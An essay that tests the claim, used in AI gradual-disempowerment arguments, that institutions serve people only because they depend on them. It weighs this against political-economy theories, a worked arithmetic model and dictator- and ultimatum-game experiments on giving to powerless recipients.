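# Why institutions serve people who give them no leverage

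## The claim that institutions serve the people they need

The dependence thesis is the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them, and only to the extent that they do. On this view, a government builds schools because it wants taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm pays good wages because good workers can leave. Scholars of politics have long made this argument about taxes, armies and the vote. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted it because they expect machines to do most of the work that now makes people useful. But governments also look after many people who are of little use to them, such as pensioners, small children and people with severe disabilities. Either the thesis is at least partly wrong, or these people have more leverage than they seem to.

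Leverage is the ability to make an institution better or worse off by working, paying taxes, serving in the army, voting, rioting or leaving.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a much-discussed January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that states have stayed roughly in line with people's interests because they need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fill the armies. It argues that economies and cultures have stayed in line for the same reason. If AI systems come to do all this better and more cheaply, that reason for serving people disappears, even if every AI does exactly what its owner tells it.

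Duvenaud, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, was blunter in a January 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He said Western states have treated their people well for two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, giving the example that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. In his view, ordinary people have never had much control over their governments, even democratic ones, and this has been bearable because whoever ruled still needed them. He would be less afraid of a government of machines that still needed people than of a human dictator who did not.

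One minor, recent example is Canada's COVID-19 lockdowns. He thinks public health officials would have liked longer ones, and that the government ended them because the economy needed people back at work. That may be so, but plenty of voters also wanted the lockdowns to end. His older example comes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. On this account, armies with muskets were beating knights and badly armed peasants in the 1700s, and a musket army needed many soldiers with some education, so Prussia began to school its people despite resistance from its elites. The chronology is loose, since knights had left European battlefields well before then. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summed up the lesson as being that competition between states produced democracy, rather than moral enlightenment.

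A companion argument is called the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that strike oil and then neglect their people. It holds that powerful actors, such as states, companies and large bureaucracies, have only two reasons to care about anyone else. The first is return on investment, because people yield taxes or profits, and healthier, better-educated people yield more of both. The second is that people can remove the powerful through votes or a believable threat of revolt. On this account, return on investment explains schools, roads and fair courts, as well as safety nets if they encourage people to risk starting a business. It also explains why Silicon Valley firms give their engineers free meals and laundry. These perks add little revenue directly, but they help a firm keep workers whom competitors would gladly hire.

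A rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, gains little by making its people more productive. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would gain equally little. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes rose to shares like those, governments would have begun to lose their incentive to make people more productive.

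By 2026 other writers were using the thesis as a premise. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI, adopts Kulveit and colleagues' claim and concludes that governments should pass such a tax before they lose every incentive to do so. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies building AI, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the economy's need for the whole population ultimately backs up democracy, and that the social contract may stop working without that need.

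The examples are sometimes weaker than the argument they support. *Position* cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. But in Oman, under a sultan funded by oil, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per head and an equally durable autocrat, yet its infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler depended much on his subjects' taxes, so taxes cannot explain the difference. Fear of revolt might explain it, but that would be another form of leverage.

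### Who has leverage

In an online discussion of the disempowerment paper, one reader asked why modern economies support so many people who take no part in them. If institutions served only taxpayers, voters and customers, they should have started neglecting everyone else long ago. American welfare programs give an idea of the scale of this support. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, lists Social Security for retired and disabled people and for survivors, Medicare for the health costs of the old and of some disabled people, Medicaid for people on low incomes, and cash grants for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. Most of this money goes to people who do not work.

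Another reader replied that the people who take part care about those who don't. Workers and voters have parents and children, and look after them even at a loss. The same reader added that history has many cases of genocide and eugenics against people whom others thought useless, often when resources were not scarce.

Any test of the thesis depends on picking people with little enough leverage. In a typical rich democracy the groups stand roughly like this:

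| Group | Work and taxes | Votes | Leverage that others may use for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Little work, some taxes | Yes | Grown-up children; workers who expect to retire |
| Disabled adults | Some, varying with the disability | Some | Relatives, carers, campaign groups |
| Children at home | None yet | None | Parents, who work and vote |
| Children in state care | None yet | None | Very little: some relatives, sympathetic strangers |
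| Resident non-citizens | Often a good deal | Usually none in national elections | Employers, relatives with citizenship |
| People abroad | Almost none, apart from trade | None | Emigrants, churches, sympathetic voters |

Pensioners are a poor test of whether institutions serve people who give them no leverage, even though they are often seen as a burden. They can vote, and how the government treats them affects whether workers trust it. If a government broke its promise to today's pensioners, workers would doubt that they would receive their own pensions. Paying pensions is therefore partly a way of serving workers, whom the government still needs.

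Children are a better test, but most will grow up to work, so a ruler who thinks only of return on investment has reason to pay for their schooling. That includes healthy children in state care, but not a child in state care who is so severely disabled that paid work will never be possible. If institutions treat that child well, return on investment can't be why, and the child has no parent to vote on their behalf. People abroad are nearly as good a test if their countries are too poor and weak to matter to the donor. Many non-citizens have economic leverage but no vote, so their treatment helps to show whether leverage or the vote protects people.

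Leverage is also easy to overrate. It depends on whether an institution would lose something it can't easily do without. A company may badly need workers but not any particular worker, and if it has plenty of applicants, it can treat its staff poorly and replace those who leave. Unrest doesn't reliably give people leverage either. Belarusians protested against Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election, but he stayed in power.

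### Other reasons for serving people

The explanation closest to the dependence thesis is voting by relatives. Parents and carers use their votes and jobs on behalf of somebody who has neither. This indirect leverage can come from sympathetic strangers as well as family.

A norm is a shared rule about how people ought to treat one another. People may follow it out of conscience or because others would disapprove if they didn't. A nurse who is gentle with a patient who never has visitors, when nobody is watching, is following a norm out of conscience alone.

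An ideology is a set of political or religious beliefs about who is owed what. A party that believes in a right to a decent income will pay people who could never help it win an election. Ideology has also led governments to destroy people who were useful to them.

An institution has legitimacy when its subjects and officials believe it has the right to rule. A government that left its disabled citizens to die might lose its legitimacy and then have to compel people who used to obey voluntarily.

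Elite altruism is powerful people's concern for the welfare of others for its own sake. Amodei gives several possible examples. He credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV abroad, with saving tens of millions of lives in the developing world. He reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and he suggests that companies might one day keep paying employees long after those employees stop producing anything of value. But he also appeals to leverage. He warns billionaires who are unmoved by the moral case for higher taxes that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one designed by a mob.

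For testing the thesis, the important difference between these explanations is whether they work through somebody else's leverage. Voting by relatives always does, and elite altruism never does, although altruists need power of their own to help anybody. Norms, ideology and legitimacy can work either way. A minister may protect disabled people because she would be ashamed not to, or because newspapers and voters would punish her if she didn't. She would call both motives decency, and in ordinary circumstances an observer could not tell them apart, because she would sign the same budget in either case.

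The two explanations predict different outcomes when the people who would punish an institution for neglecting others lose their own leverage. Suppose a disabled man receives good care because his sister votes and pays taxes. If machines make her work worthless and the government stops caring how she votes, he loses his protection too. If he receives care because officials think they owe it to him, her loss of leverage doesn't directly affect it. So a finding that today's welfare states depend largely on indirect leverage would weaken the hope that the care of pensioners shows how institutions would treat everyone else if they lost their leverage.

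The appeal to relatives doesn't explain why they care. The sister's vote brings her concern for her brother into politics, but it did not create that concern, and in many cases she gets nothing from him that would explain it. Indirect leverage always depends on some affection or sense of duty that is not itself a response to leverage. Even if relatives' votes accounted for all disability support, the thesis would hold only for institutions, because the people inside and around them would still look after others they don't need.

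It is hard to say how far such concern could protect people by itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud compared humanity's possible future with that of monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. The monkeys have nothing to bargain with. A single government that valued monkeys could set aside a protected forest. Without such a government, the city would spread one plot at a time, until somebody living next to the last trees wanted the land. So good values may be enough when the people who hold them can also restrain everyone else. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that things will go this far, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that economic power will concentrate among some humans without leaving human hands. Most people would still have lost their leverage in that case, and their treatment would depend heavily on the consciences of the few who kept it.

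### Necessary, sufficient, or decisive in the long run

People who argue for the dependence thesis tend to slide between claims of very different strength.

One claim is that an institution treats people well only if it depends on them or on somebody who takes their side. A single clear case of an institution making a real sacrifice to keep serving a group would refute this, provided the group had no leverage and nobody used leverage on its behalf. HIV patients abroad who are treated through an American government programme seem to be a candidate, since they do not vote in American elections or pay American taxes. A defender of the claim will answer that some American voters care about these patients, or that the programme earns goodwill for American diplomats, and either might be true. But in a democracy some voter will nearly always sympathise with any given group, and if that counts as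 leverage, no observation could refute the claim. A defender has to show who pressed the government and what it stood to lose by refusing.

Another claim, that people can count on good treatment from an institution that needs them, is false as stated. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. Duvenaud names the Soviet Union and Cambodia among the worst governments in history, and both needed their farmers. He also makes a weaker claim, that even the worst governments have not killed more than some small fraction of their people. But by most estimates the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodians or more, which is not a small fraction. Perhaps being needed still guarantees a very low minimum of protection, since a regime that killed all its farmers would soon starve. A government that knowingly destroyed the workers it was living on would be evidence against even this,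 and Cambodia comes uncomfortably close to being an example.

The claim that dependence is sufficient for good treatment matters less to the argument about AI than its prominence suggests. Even if Prussia built schools because it needed soldiers, it would not follow that a state that no longer needed soldiers would close its schools. The warning about AI follows only if dependence is also necessary for good treatment, or at least if good treatment erodes without it. Duvenaud says only that the way these states arose is "maybe evidence" that the process can run in reverse.

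He seems to believe that dependence is the main influence over the long run, which is probably the most defensible version of the claim. Norms and laws may last for a good while after their material support has gone. When 80,000 Hours suggested to him that Britain was unlikely to cancel elections as soon as machines took people's jobs, he agreed, and said he expected support for democracy to weaken gradually. Competition would drive this change, because states that spend heavily on people who add nothing to their strength may fall behind states that don't. Supporters of this view often cite the example of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron could arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and as it spread, power and wealth became less concentrated.

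Good treatment would count against the long-run version if it outlasted a group's leverage by generations with no sign of decay. It would also count against it if it began before the group had any leverage and persisted without the state losing its place among its rivals. Norway is not a clear example of the first case, even though it went on sharing the money after it grew rich on oil. Norwegians had a working democracy before the oil came and have kept their votes ever since, so their case cannot separate the effect of old norms from the effect of elections.

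The long-run claim also needs a date. Without one, a supporter can say of any surviving welfare state that its decline hasn't started yet. Duvenaud's story spans two or three centuries, which would be too long to test on pensions, for instance, because the first national old-age pension, Germany's, dates only from 1889.

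## What theories of politics predict for people without leverage

Several theories of politics start from something close to the dependence thesis, the assumption that rulers and parties want above all to win and keep power. Most of these theories predict that people with nothing to offer or threaten will get only a share of what the ruler provides for everyone, such as clean water. But welfare states also pay for wheelchairs and foster homes, so the theories must be leaving something out.

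### Goods for everyone and goods for supporters

In selectorate theory, how a leader treats her people depends on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest number of them whose support she needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is often about half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition a small group of powerful people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) works out the mathematics, and their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, expands the theory.

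A leader can spend her budget on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go to people she chooses, or on public goods, such as peace and honest courts, which reach everybody. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. Suppose she has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each resident. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each $100, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, so they would rather have the public good. She switches to the public good once she needs more than 50 supporters.

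A beggar outside the winning coalition gets nothing from the leader who needs 10 supporters and $20 from the leader who needs 100, although he has no leverage over either. So the theory can explain why people without leverage live better in democracies without assuming that anyone cares about them. They benefit because the leader needs the support of many other people.

This only works for goods that are hard to withhold from individuals. A government can give a disability pension or a care-home bed to one person and refuse it to another, and in the theory these goods go to the leader's supporters. The theory therefore predicts that a severely disabled adult who cannot support anyone politically will benefit from honest courts but will not be given a wheelchair. Yet democracies do buy wheelchairs for such people, which the model cannot explain because it assumes that nobody cares what happens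 to anyone else.

The size of the selectorate also matters because it affects how much a leader must spend to keep supporters loyal. A challenger can promise to spend the whole budget on his backers, but once in office he will choose his lasting coalition afresh. If he needs 100 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of staying in favour. The present leader can therefore spend less to keep her supporters loyal. A nominal vote gives people little leverage when the leader can easily replace them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders would most like an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections.

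Selectorate theory doesn't predict what a leader does with the money she keeps. The main examples in the theory are theft and saving for a crisis, but she could also build children's hospitals. Differences in how leaders used this money may partly explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea differed so much. Elites have the most room to act altruistically in regimes where people have the least leverage, but the theory gives no reason to expect such altruism or rule it out.

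The researchers who proposed the theory report that measures of public health, education and social security improve as the winning coalition grows. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on how well the theory suits autocracies, objects that the theory's two groups mean little where no formal institution settles who takes power. It also criticises how researchers measure the groups.

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) applies similar reasoning to parties that compete for votes. Its example, in round numbers, is a country of 100 people with £1 each, where the government could tax all of it and build sewers worth £3 to every resident. Only 50 people can vote. If one party promises the sewers, its rival can tax everybody, promise 33 of the voters slightly more than £3 each in cash, and win about two-thirds of the vote. The other 17 voters and all 50 non-voters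 get nothing. If everyone can vote, 33 bought votes are too few to win, so both parties promise sewers. The 17 voters who would have missed out on the cash gain a good deal from the wider franchise, and the other 33 lose almost nothing. An elite might therefore share the vote without being threatened.

Lizzeri and Persico have in mind the sewers of nineteenth-century Britain. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. They quote an 1838 report by William Farr, which said that epidemics from the east end of London spread west and killed people there too. Voters could not keep themselves healthy without also draining the streets of people who had no vote. This protected the poor, but it was hardly leverage, since they couldn't offer to stop spreading cholera in exchange for other benefits, such as a pension.

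In the full version of the model, parties give no transfers to people without a vote, which Lizzeri and Persico regard as obvious. They also show that if no public good is worth having, every member of the elite opposes a wider franchise. So the elite will support a wider franchise only if its members want a public good, such as sewers, for themselves and can get it more easily by letting others vote.

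### Concessions to people who might revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue instead that the rich gave poor men the vote because they feared revolution. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most years the poor have no chance of overthrowing the elite, so it gives them nothing. Now and then, perhaps after a lost war or in a slump, they could succeed. The elite can then buy them off with transfers until the danger passes, or give them the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves.

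The poor know that the transfers will stop, so whether they accept them depends on how soon the next dangerous year is likely to come. Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, the elite can transfer at most 6 more, and a successful revolt would bring the family 13 a year for good. Suppose also that people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, and let q be the chance that any given year is dangerous. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, then in such a year its offer is worth as much to the family as a steady income of 10.6 + 5.4q. This is more than 13 only if q is above about 0.44. If dangerous years are rarer, the family will join the revolt unless it gets the vote, which would bring it 16 every year.

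Oddly, then, the theory predicts that poor people who are organised enough to be dangerous most of the time will get welfare but not the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and an early welfare state, but no full democracy until 1919.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite has no reason to give anything to a group that can never revolt. But a bedridden widow still gets as much as a rioting docker, because they assume for simplicity that the government can't direct money to particular people. If it could, the elite would pay only the dockers. A revolution might not help the widow either, since they also assume that the rebels could refuse a share to anyone who hadn't taken part.

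Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, similarly object that this account leaves no room for a ruler who buys off only some of the poor. They add the threat of revolt to selectorate theory. In their version, public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly make people better off but also help them to organise. Revolts threaten rulers with mid-sized winning coalitions, because discontented people can't organise when the coalition is very small and people have little to be discontented about when it is large. A threatened ruler can provide more public goods to remove the grievance, or fewer to make rebellion harder.

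How a ruler responds to a threat of revolt depends partly on where her money comes from. Cutting public goods shrinks the economy, which hurts a ruler who relies on taxes much more than one who relies on oil or foreign aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this across countries and found that under threat of revolt, governments with oil or aid income tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without it tended to provide more and to democratise. For the dependence thesis, this means that different kinds of leverage are not independent. A threat of revolt wins concessions most easily from a ruler who already needs people's work. If people lose their economic leverage, their ability to riot may bring censorship and policing instead of concessions.

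The ability to coordinate also matters in Persico's *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (2023). Where rulers can see whom people support and punish them for it, people back the politician they expect to win, even if another has promised them more. That is discouraging for housebound people, for example, who seldom meet one another and would find it hard to coordinate.

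The British evidence doesn't clearly favour either account of why the vote was extended. If fear of revolution drove the reforms, more money should have reached the poor soon afterwards. But Lizzeri and Persico point out that spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. Meanwhile, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, much of it for sewers, water and roads. Acemoglu and Robinson can point to state pensions and health insurance, but those came in 1906–14, decades after the main reforms. Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and colleagues later argued that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality.

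Acemoglu and Robinson also allow a large exception to their theory. They think British women got the vote mostly because attitudes to women had changed. Suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that votes for women made little difference to how much the poor took from the rich, so values could decide the matter. If they are right, norms can protect people without leverage when protecting them costs little. Lifelong care for a severely disabled person is expensive, but few people need it, so the total cost might still be small for a rich state.

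### Power and public image

All these theories predict that a disabled child and a drug addict with equally little power will fare equally badly, but governments treat them differently. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, explain the difference by public image. They sort groups into four types, based on how much political power a group has and whether the public thinks well of it.

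| Type | Power | Public image | Examples | Expected treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Strong | Good | The elderly, veterans, business | More help than the policy's aims justify |
| Contenders | Strong | Bad | The rich, big unions | Quiet benefits, and burdens that look heavier than they are |
| Dependents | Weak | Good | Children, mothers, disabled people | Sympathy and too little money |
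| Deviants | Weak | Bad | Criminals, drug addicts | More punishment than does any good |

Schneider and Ingram placed groups by guessing how a politician might see them. For instance, they put minorities among the contenders, but noted that some officials regard minorities as oppressed.

A politician deciding whether to help a group has to consider how its members and everyone else will react. Helping veterans pleases both veterans and the public. Punishing criminals pleases the public, and criminals can't retaliate at the polls. The public also approves of helping children and disabled people, but they can't reward a politician who does. Schneider and Ingram expect politicians to respond with symbolic laws that cost little, and to leave the real work to families, charities or local government. The help these groups do get tends to carry a stigma. Schneider and Ingram noted that in the United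 States, farmers got subsidies without an income test, but students had to prove financial need.

Deviants have gained mostly through the courts. Politicians who help criminals can then say they had no choice, because the same constitutional rights protect everyone. A norm written into law can thus help people most voters dislike, as long as governments obey judges.

Schneider and Ingram present a group's public image as an influence separate from power as political scientists usually understand it, but in their account image works largely through other people's power. A politician helps children because voters like children, so children have indirect leverage through sympathetic strangers instead of relatives. If she no longer needed those voters, she could ignore their opinions of any group. But Schneider and Ingram also say that officials hold stereotypes of their own, and those would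 remain even if officials didn't need voters.

The theory is testable because a group's public image can change while its power stays the same. People with AIDS are an example. Some Americans saw them as little better than criminals, but a kinder view became possible when people learned that children, haemophiliacs and the basketball player Magic Johnson also had the virus. If policy then becomes more generous while the patients have no more power than before, their power cannot explain the change.

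To test this theory, researchers have to measure a group's image separately from its treatment. Otherwise they may infer from a group's punishment that the public dislikes it, and then use that dislike to explain the punishment. In *Social Construction (Continued)*, Lieberman argued that the theory was circular, and used the history of African-Americans in the welfare state to show that policies and institutions change the images of groups. Ingram and Schneider replied that they wanted to understand influence in both directions. Ingram and Schneider had suggested measuring images through surveys and the language of laws and speeches, but Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, noted that after nearly 25 years nobody had systematically sorted politically important groups into the theory's four types.

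### Benefits that voters may need themselves

Pensions and disability benefits can also win votes from people who feel no sympathy for anyone. A healthy worker may lose the ability to work and will probably grow old, so she can support generous benefits out of self-interest, as a kind of insurance. Suppose 5 workers in every 100 will become unable to work. Paying each of them £15,000 a year would cost the other 95 about £790 a year each. A worker who can't tell which group she will be in may think that is good value.

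The insurance argument says that people who have lost their leverage get help because people with leverage set up that help in case they needed it themselves. This explains help only for misfortunes that can still happen to voters, such as losing the use of their legs, and no voter can become someone who was born with a severe intellectual disability. A voter might want cover in case she has a child with such a disability, but then the argument relies on her love for the child as well as her self-interest. If insurance were the whole explanation, an injured worker would get considerably more than an equally disabled person who had never been able to work, and foreigners abroad would get nothing.

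The American welfare state has roughly that shape. Quadagno (1987), in *Theories of the Welfare State*, describes it as split between social insurance for the majority and assistance for the poor. We would also expect this split if voters thought that people who had paid in deserved more, so it doesn't prove that voters are acting out of self-interest.

Quadagno also reviews an older theory that almost reverses the dependence thesis, in which people get help because the economy doesn't need them. Some scholars held that industrial countries develop welfare states more or less automatically, because industry has no use for the labour of the old, the sick and the disabled, and families stop looking after them. But a study of 59 countries that she reports found little sign that welfare states are a by-product of industrialisation, and another of 39 countries found that strong unions or socialist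 parties had an indirect effect. People in need seem to get help only when somebody with power takes up their cause. Insurance gives organised workers a selfish reason to do so.

### A worked example

A simple arithmetic example shows how these motives combine. A party spends money where it wins the most support, as in Lizzeri and Persico's model, but the example adds terms for relatives and norms.

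A unit of money spent on a voter earns the party 1 unit of support. A unit spent on a non-voter earns nothing directly, but if he has *k* relatives who vote and each values it at *a*, it earns *k* × *a*. For a disabled man who doesn't vote but has four voting relatives who each value it at 0.3, it earns 1.2, so even a party with no compassion would help him before a voter. With three such relatives it would earn 0.9 and the voter would come first, while for an orphan with no relatives it would earn nothing.

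Now suppose that 85 voters each place a small value, 0.01, on the government treating helpless people fairly. A unit spent on the orphan now earns 0.85. The party will still help voters first. But a voter's tenth benefit presumably pleases him less than his first, and once the return on voters falls below 0.85, the orphan gets something too. The same concern for fairness raises the return on the disabled man from 1.2 to 2.05. If 50 voters also think they might need his benefit one day, and each values the unit at an extra 0.01 for that reason, the return rises to 2.55.

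Voters can resent spending as well as approve of it. If a prisoner, one of the people Schneider and Ingram class as deviants, has two loyal relatives who each value a unit of spending on him at 0.3, that unit brings the party 0.6 in support. But if the 85 voters each object to it at 0.01, the net effect is −0.25, and the party gains support by taking something away from him.

These figures don't scale up to a whole country. If 8,500 voters each cared at 0.01, the orphan would bring in 85, and every party would compete to give him large sums. Most voters in a large country will never hear of him, so the average concern per voter must be far lower. Still, a very weak concern shared by many people can add up to as much as the strong concern of a family.

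So far the numbers measure support, which is valuable only to a ruler who needs it. The value to her of spending a unit on somebody can be written like this:

value = d × (v + k × a + norms + insurance) + h

Here v is 1 for a voter and 0 for anyone else, d is how much the ruler depends on voters, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and h is how much she personally cares about the person.

If d falls to 0, the disabled man's relatives still love him, the 85 voters still want fairness and workers still fear disability, but none of this gives the ruler a reason to act any more. The voter's own 1 also drops out, so he is no better off than the orphan. Only h remains, so each of them gets help only if the ruler cares more about him than about whatever else she could buy.

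They need not all lose help at the same time. Suppose h is 0 for everybody and she could instead spend the unit on a palace worth 0.5 to her. The orphan, at 0.85, loses his help once d falls below about 0.59. The voter loses his below 0.5, and the disabled man, at 2.55, keeps his until d is about 0.2. So if rulers slowly came to depend less on people, those with the least indirect leverage should suffer first, which would give voters some warning.

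A ruler who no longer needs voters may still need soldiers and officials. In selectorate theory, this means her winning coalition has shrunk. If five generals keep her in power and each cares about fairness at 0.01, the orphan brings in 0.05. A general's disabled daughter brings in 0.35 if her father also values the unit at 0.3, as each of the man's relatives did. The orphan therefore brings in a seventh as much as the daughter. When a whole electorate mattered, he brought in 0.85, compared with 1.15 for a disabled person with one devoted relative, or about three-quarters as much. Each general's support is worth far more to the ruler than one voter's was, but that raises the orphan's and the daughter's figures in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

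The example treats h as fixed, but h probably depends on the society around the ruler. A ruler who grew up among people who looked after orphans may keep caring about orphans long after other people's opinions have stopped affecting her career, but her successor may not.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations mostly make the same predictions in ordinary cases. For example, all of them predict that a child with devoted parents, an appealing public image and a conscientious minister will do well. The table lists observations that would favour one explanation over the others, and what each explanation implies if rulers stop needing people. It separates norms upheld by outside disapproval from those upheld by conscience.

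| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | If rulers stop needing people |
|---|---|---|
| People's own leverage | A group's benefits rise when it gains the vote or becomes harder to replace at work, and fall when it loses either | Good treatment ends |
| Voting by relatives | Children with voting parents get more than children in state care with the same needs | It ends when the relatives lose their leverage |
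| Insurance | Injured workers get more than equally disabled people who have never worked, and voters at greater risk support benefits more | It ends, though workers may want the benefits more than ever |
| Norms that others enforce | Treatment follows a group's public image while its power stays the same, and worsens where nobody can see | It ends unless the people who disapprove can still do harm |
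| Norms that officials hold by conscience | Officials treat people equally well in secret | It lasts while such people hold the posts |
| Ideology | Treatment changes when a party with different beliefs takes power, though no group's leverage has changed | It lasts while the belief does, and so does any cruelty that the belief demands |
| Legitimacy | Visible neglect of a powerless group makes officials or subjects less willing to obey | It lasts only while the ruler needs willing obedience |
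| Elite altruism | Equally secure rulers with similar incomes treat powerless people very differently, in line with their personal concerns | It lasts while altruists hold power |

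## Experiments that vary how much power the recipient has

In a laboratory, researchers can remove a person's leverage while keeping everything else about that person the same, which no election or war does. The experiments are artificial, and mostly involve students dividing a few euros' worth of counters with strangers. But they can show whether people with all the power give anything to people with none, and whether the amount falls steadily as the recipient's power falls.

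### Two simple games

Much of this research starts from the ultimatum game. One player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other, the recipient, can accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so the threat of refusal gives her leverage.

Allocators typically offer 30 to 40 per cent, according to *An instrumental approach to deception in bargaining* (Koning, 2011). An even split is the most common offer, and recipients often refuse less than 20 per cent. If both players cared only about money, the recipient would accept any offer above zero, and the allocator, knowing this, would offer the smallest amount possible.

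An allocator who offers half may want to be fair, or may only fear a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient has to accept whatever the allocator gives. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study*, combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. Allocators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average, though over a third gave nothing. They gave more to recipients who were needy or otherwise deserving.

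Individuals give to people who can neither help nor harm them, though they give less than people whose offers can be refused. The reason dictators give is less clear. Some may care what the researcher thinks, in which case they would be following a norm that others enforce rather than their own conscience.

Researchers can also remove the allocator's fear of refusal by keeping the recipient ignorant of what the allocator stands to gain. Van Dijk and Vermunt (2000) had allocators divide 100 chips that were worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient, so splitting the money equally meant giving away about 67 chips. Allocators often offered about that many when the recipient knew what the chips were worth to each of them. They offered fewer when she didn't know, since 50 chips would look fair to her.

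That average combines two kinds of people. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, first had students make nine choices between ways of sharing points with a stranger. In one, students could choose 500 points each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for themselves and 100 for the stranger. Students who mostly chose equal shares were classed as prosocial, and those who mostly chose the most points for themselves or the largest lead over the stranger were classed as self-interested. The students then divided chips as in the earlier experiment.

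The two types of student offered well-informed recipients almost the same amount, 59 and 58 chips. When the recipient was ignorant, the prosocial students offered 56, a drop small enough to be due to chance, but the self-interested students offered only 43. An offer of 43 would have given the recipient about 28 per cent of the money. As long as recipients had leverage, nobody could have told from the offers which students were fair and which were cautious. Similarly, nobody could tell from a disability budget whether the minister signed it out of shame or out of fear of the voters.

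### A little power and none at all

The two games are the ends of a scale. In a modified version that Suleiman devised in 1996, a refusal multiplies both players' shares by a number called delta, which the researcher sets anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the allocator offers 20 chips out of 100 and the recipient refuses. The players end up with the following amounts:

| Delta | Recipient gets | Allocator gets | Recipient's power |
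|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Full, as in the ultimatum game |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | Moderate |
| 0.9 | 18 | 72 | Slight |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | None, as in the dictator game |

A selfish allocator would offer at most 100 × (1 − delta) chips, and this maximum falls to zero as the recipient's power disappears. When delta is 0.9, for example, an allocator who offers nothing still keeps 90 chips after a refusal, so he has no selfish reason to offer more than 10, however angry the recipient may get.

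In their second experiment, van Dijk and colleagues had 183 students in Leiden play the game with delta at either 0 or 0.9. The average offer was 47 chips when a refusal would destroy everything and 39 when it would destroy only a tenth. Again, the drop came mainly from the self-interested students, whose average offer fell from 46 to 32, while that of the prosocial students fell from 48 to 45. The self-interested students made their offers even though they expected recipients to dislike and quite possibly refuse them. Their average of 32 was still three times as much as selfishness could justify.

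In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) found that allocators lowered their offers as the balance of power moved towards them, as the dependence thesis would predict. But offers rose again when recipients became completely powerless. Fear cannot explain this rise, because a selfish allocator would offer the least to a recipient who has no power.

Handgraaf and colleagues' explanation is that allocators see a recipient with a little power as a weak opponent to take advantage of in a negotiation, but stop seeing her as an opponent and start to feel responsible for her when she has no power. Their statistical analysis supports this, since the feeling of responsibility accounted for the higher offers. Van Dijk and Vermunt had found something similar. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* recounts that their dictators felt more strongly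 than their ultimatum-game allocators that they ought to share the money fairly.

This feeling seems closer to duty than to affection. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019), Lönnqvist and Walkowitz had 474 dictators divide €10 each. They used a standard exercise in imagining another person's perspective to try to make the dictators more generous, but it did not change how much they gave. If duty is what matters, these results are better evidence for norms than for altruism, and a duty depends on people continuing to believe in it.

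Recipients did not expect the rise. They thought they would do better with more power, and they particularly wanted to avoid having none. Handgraaf and colleagues treat this as a failure to imagine how the other side feels. Wanting some power may also be sensible, because a recipient faces one allocator rather than the average allocator. If that allocator is among the third or so of dictators who give nothing, only power could have helped the recipient.

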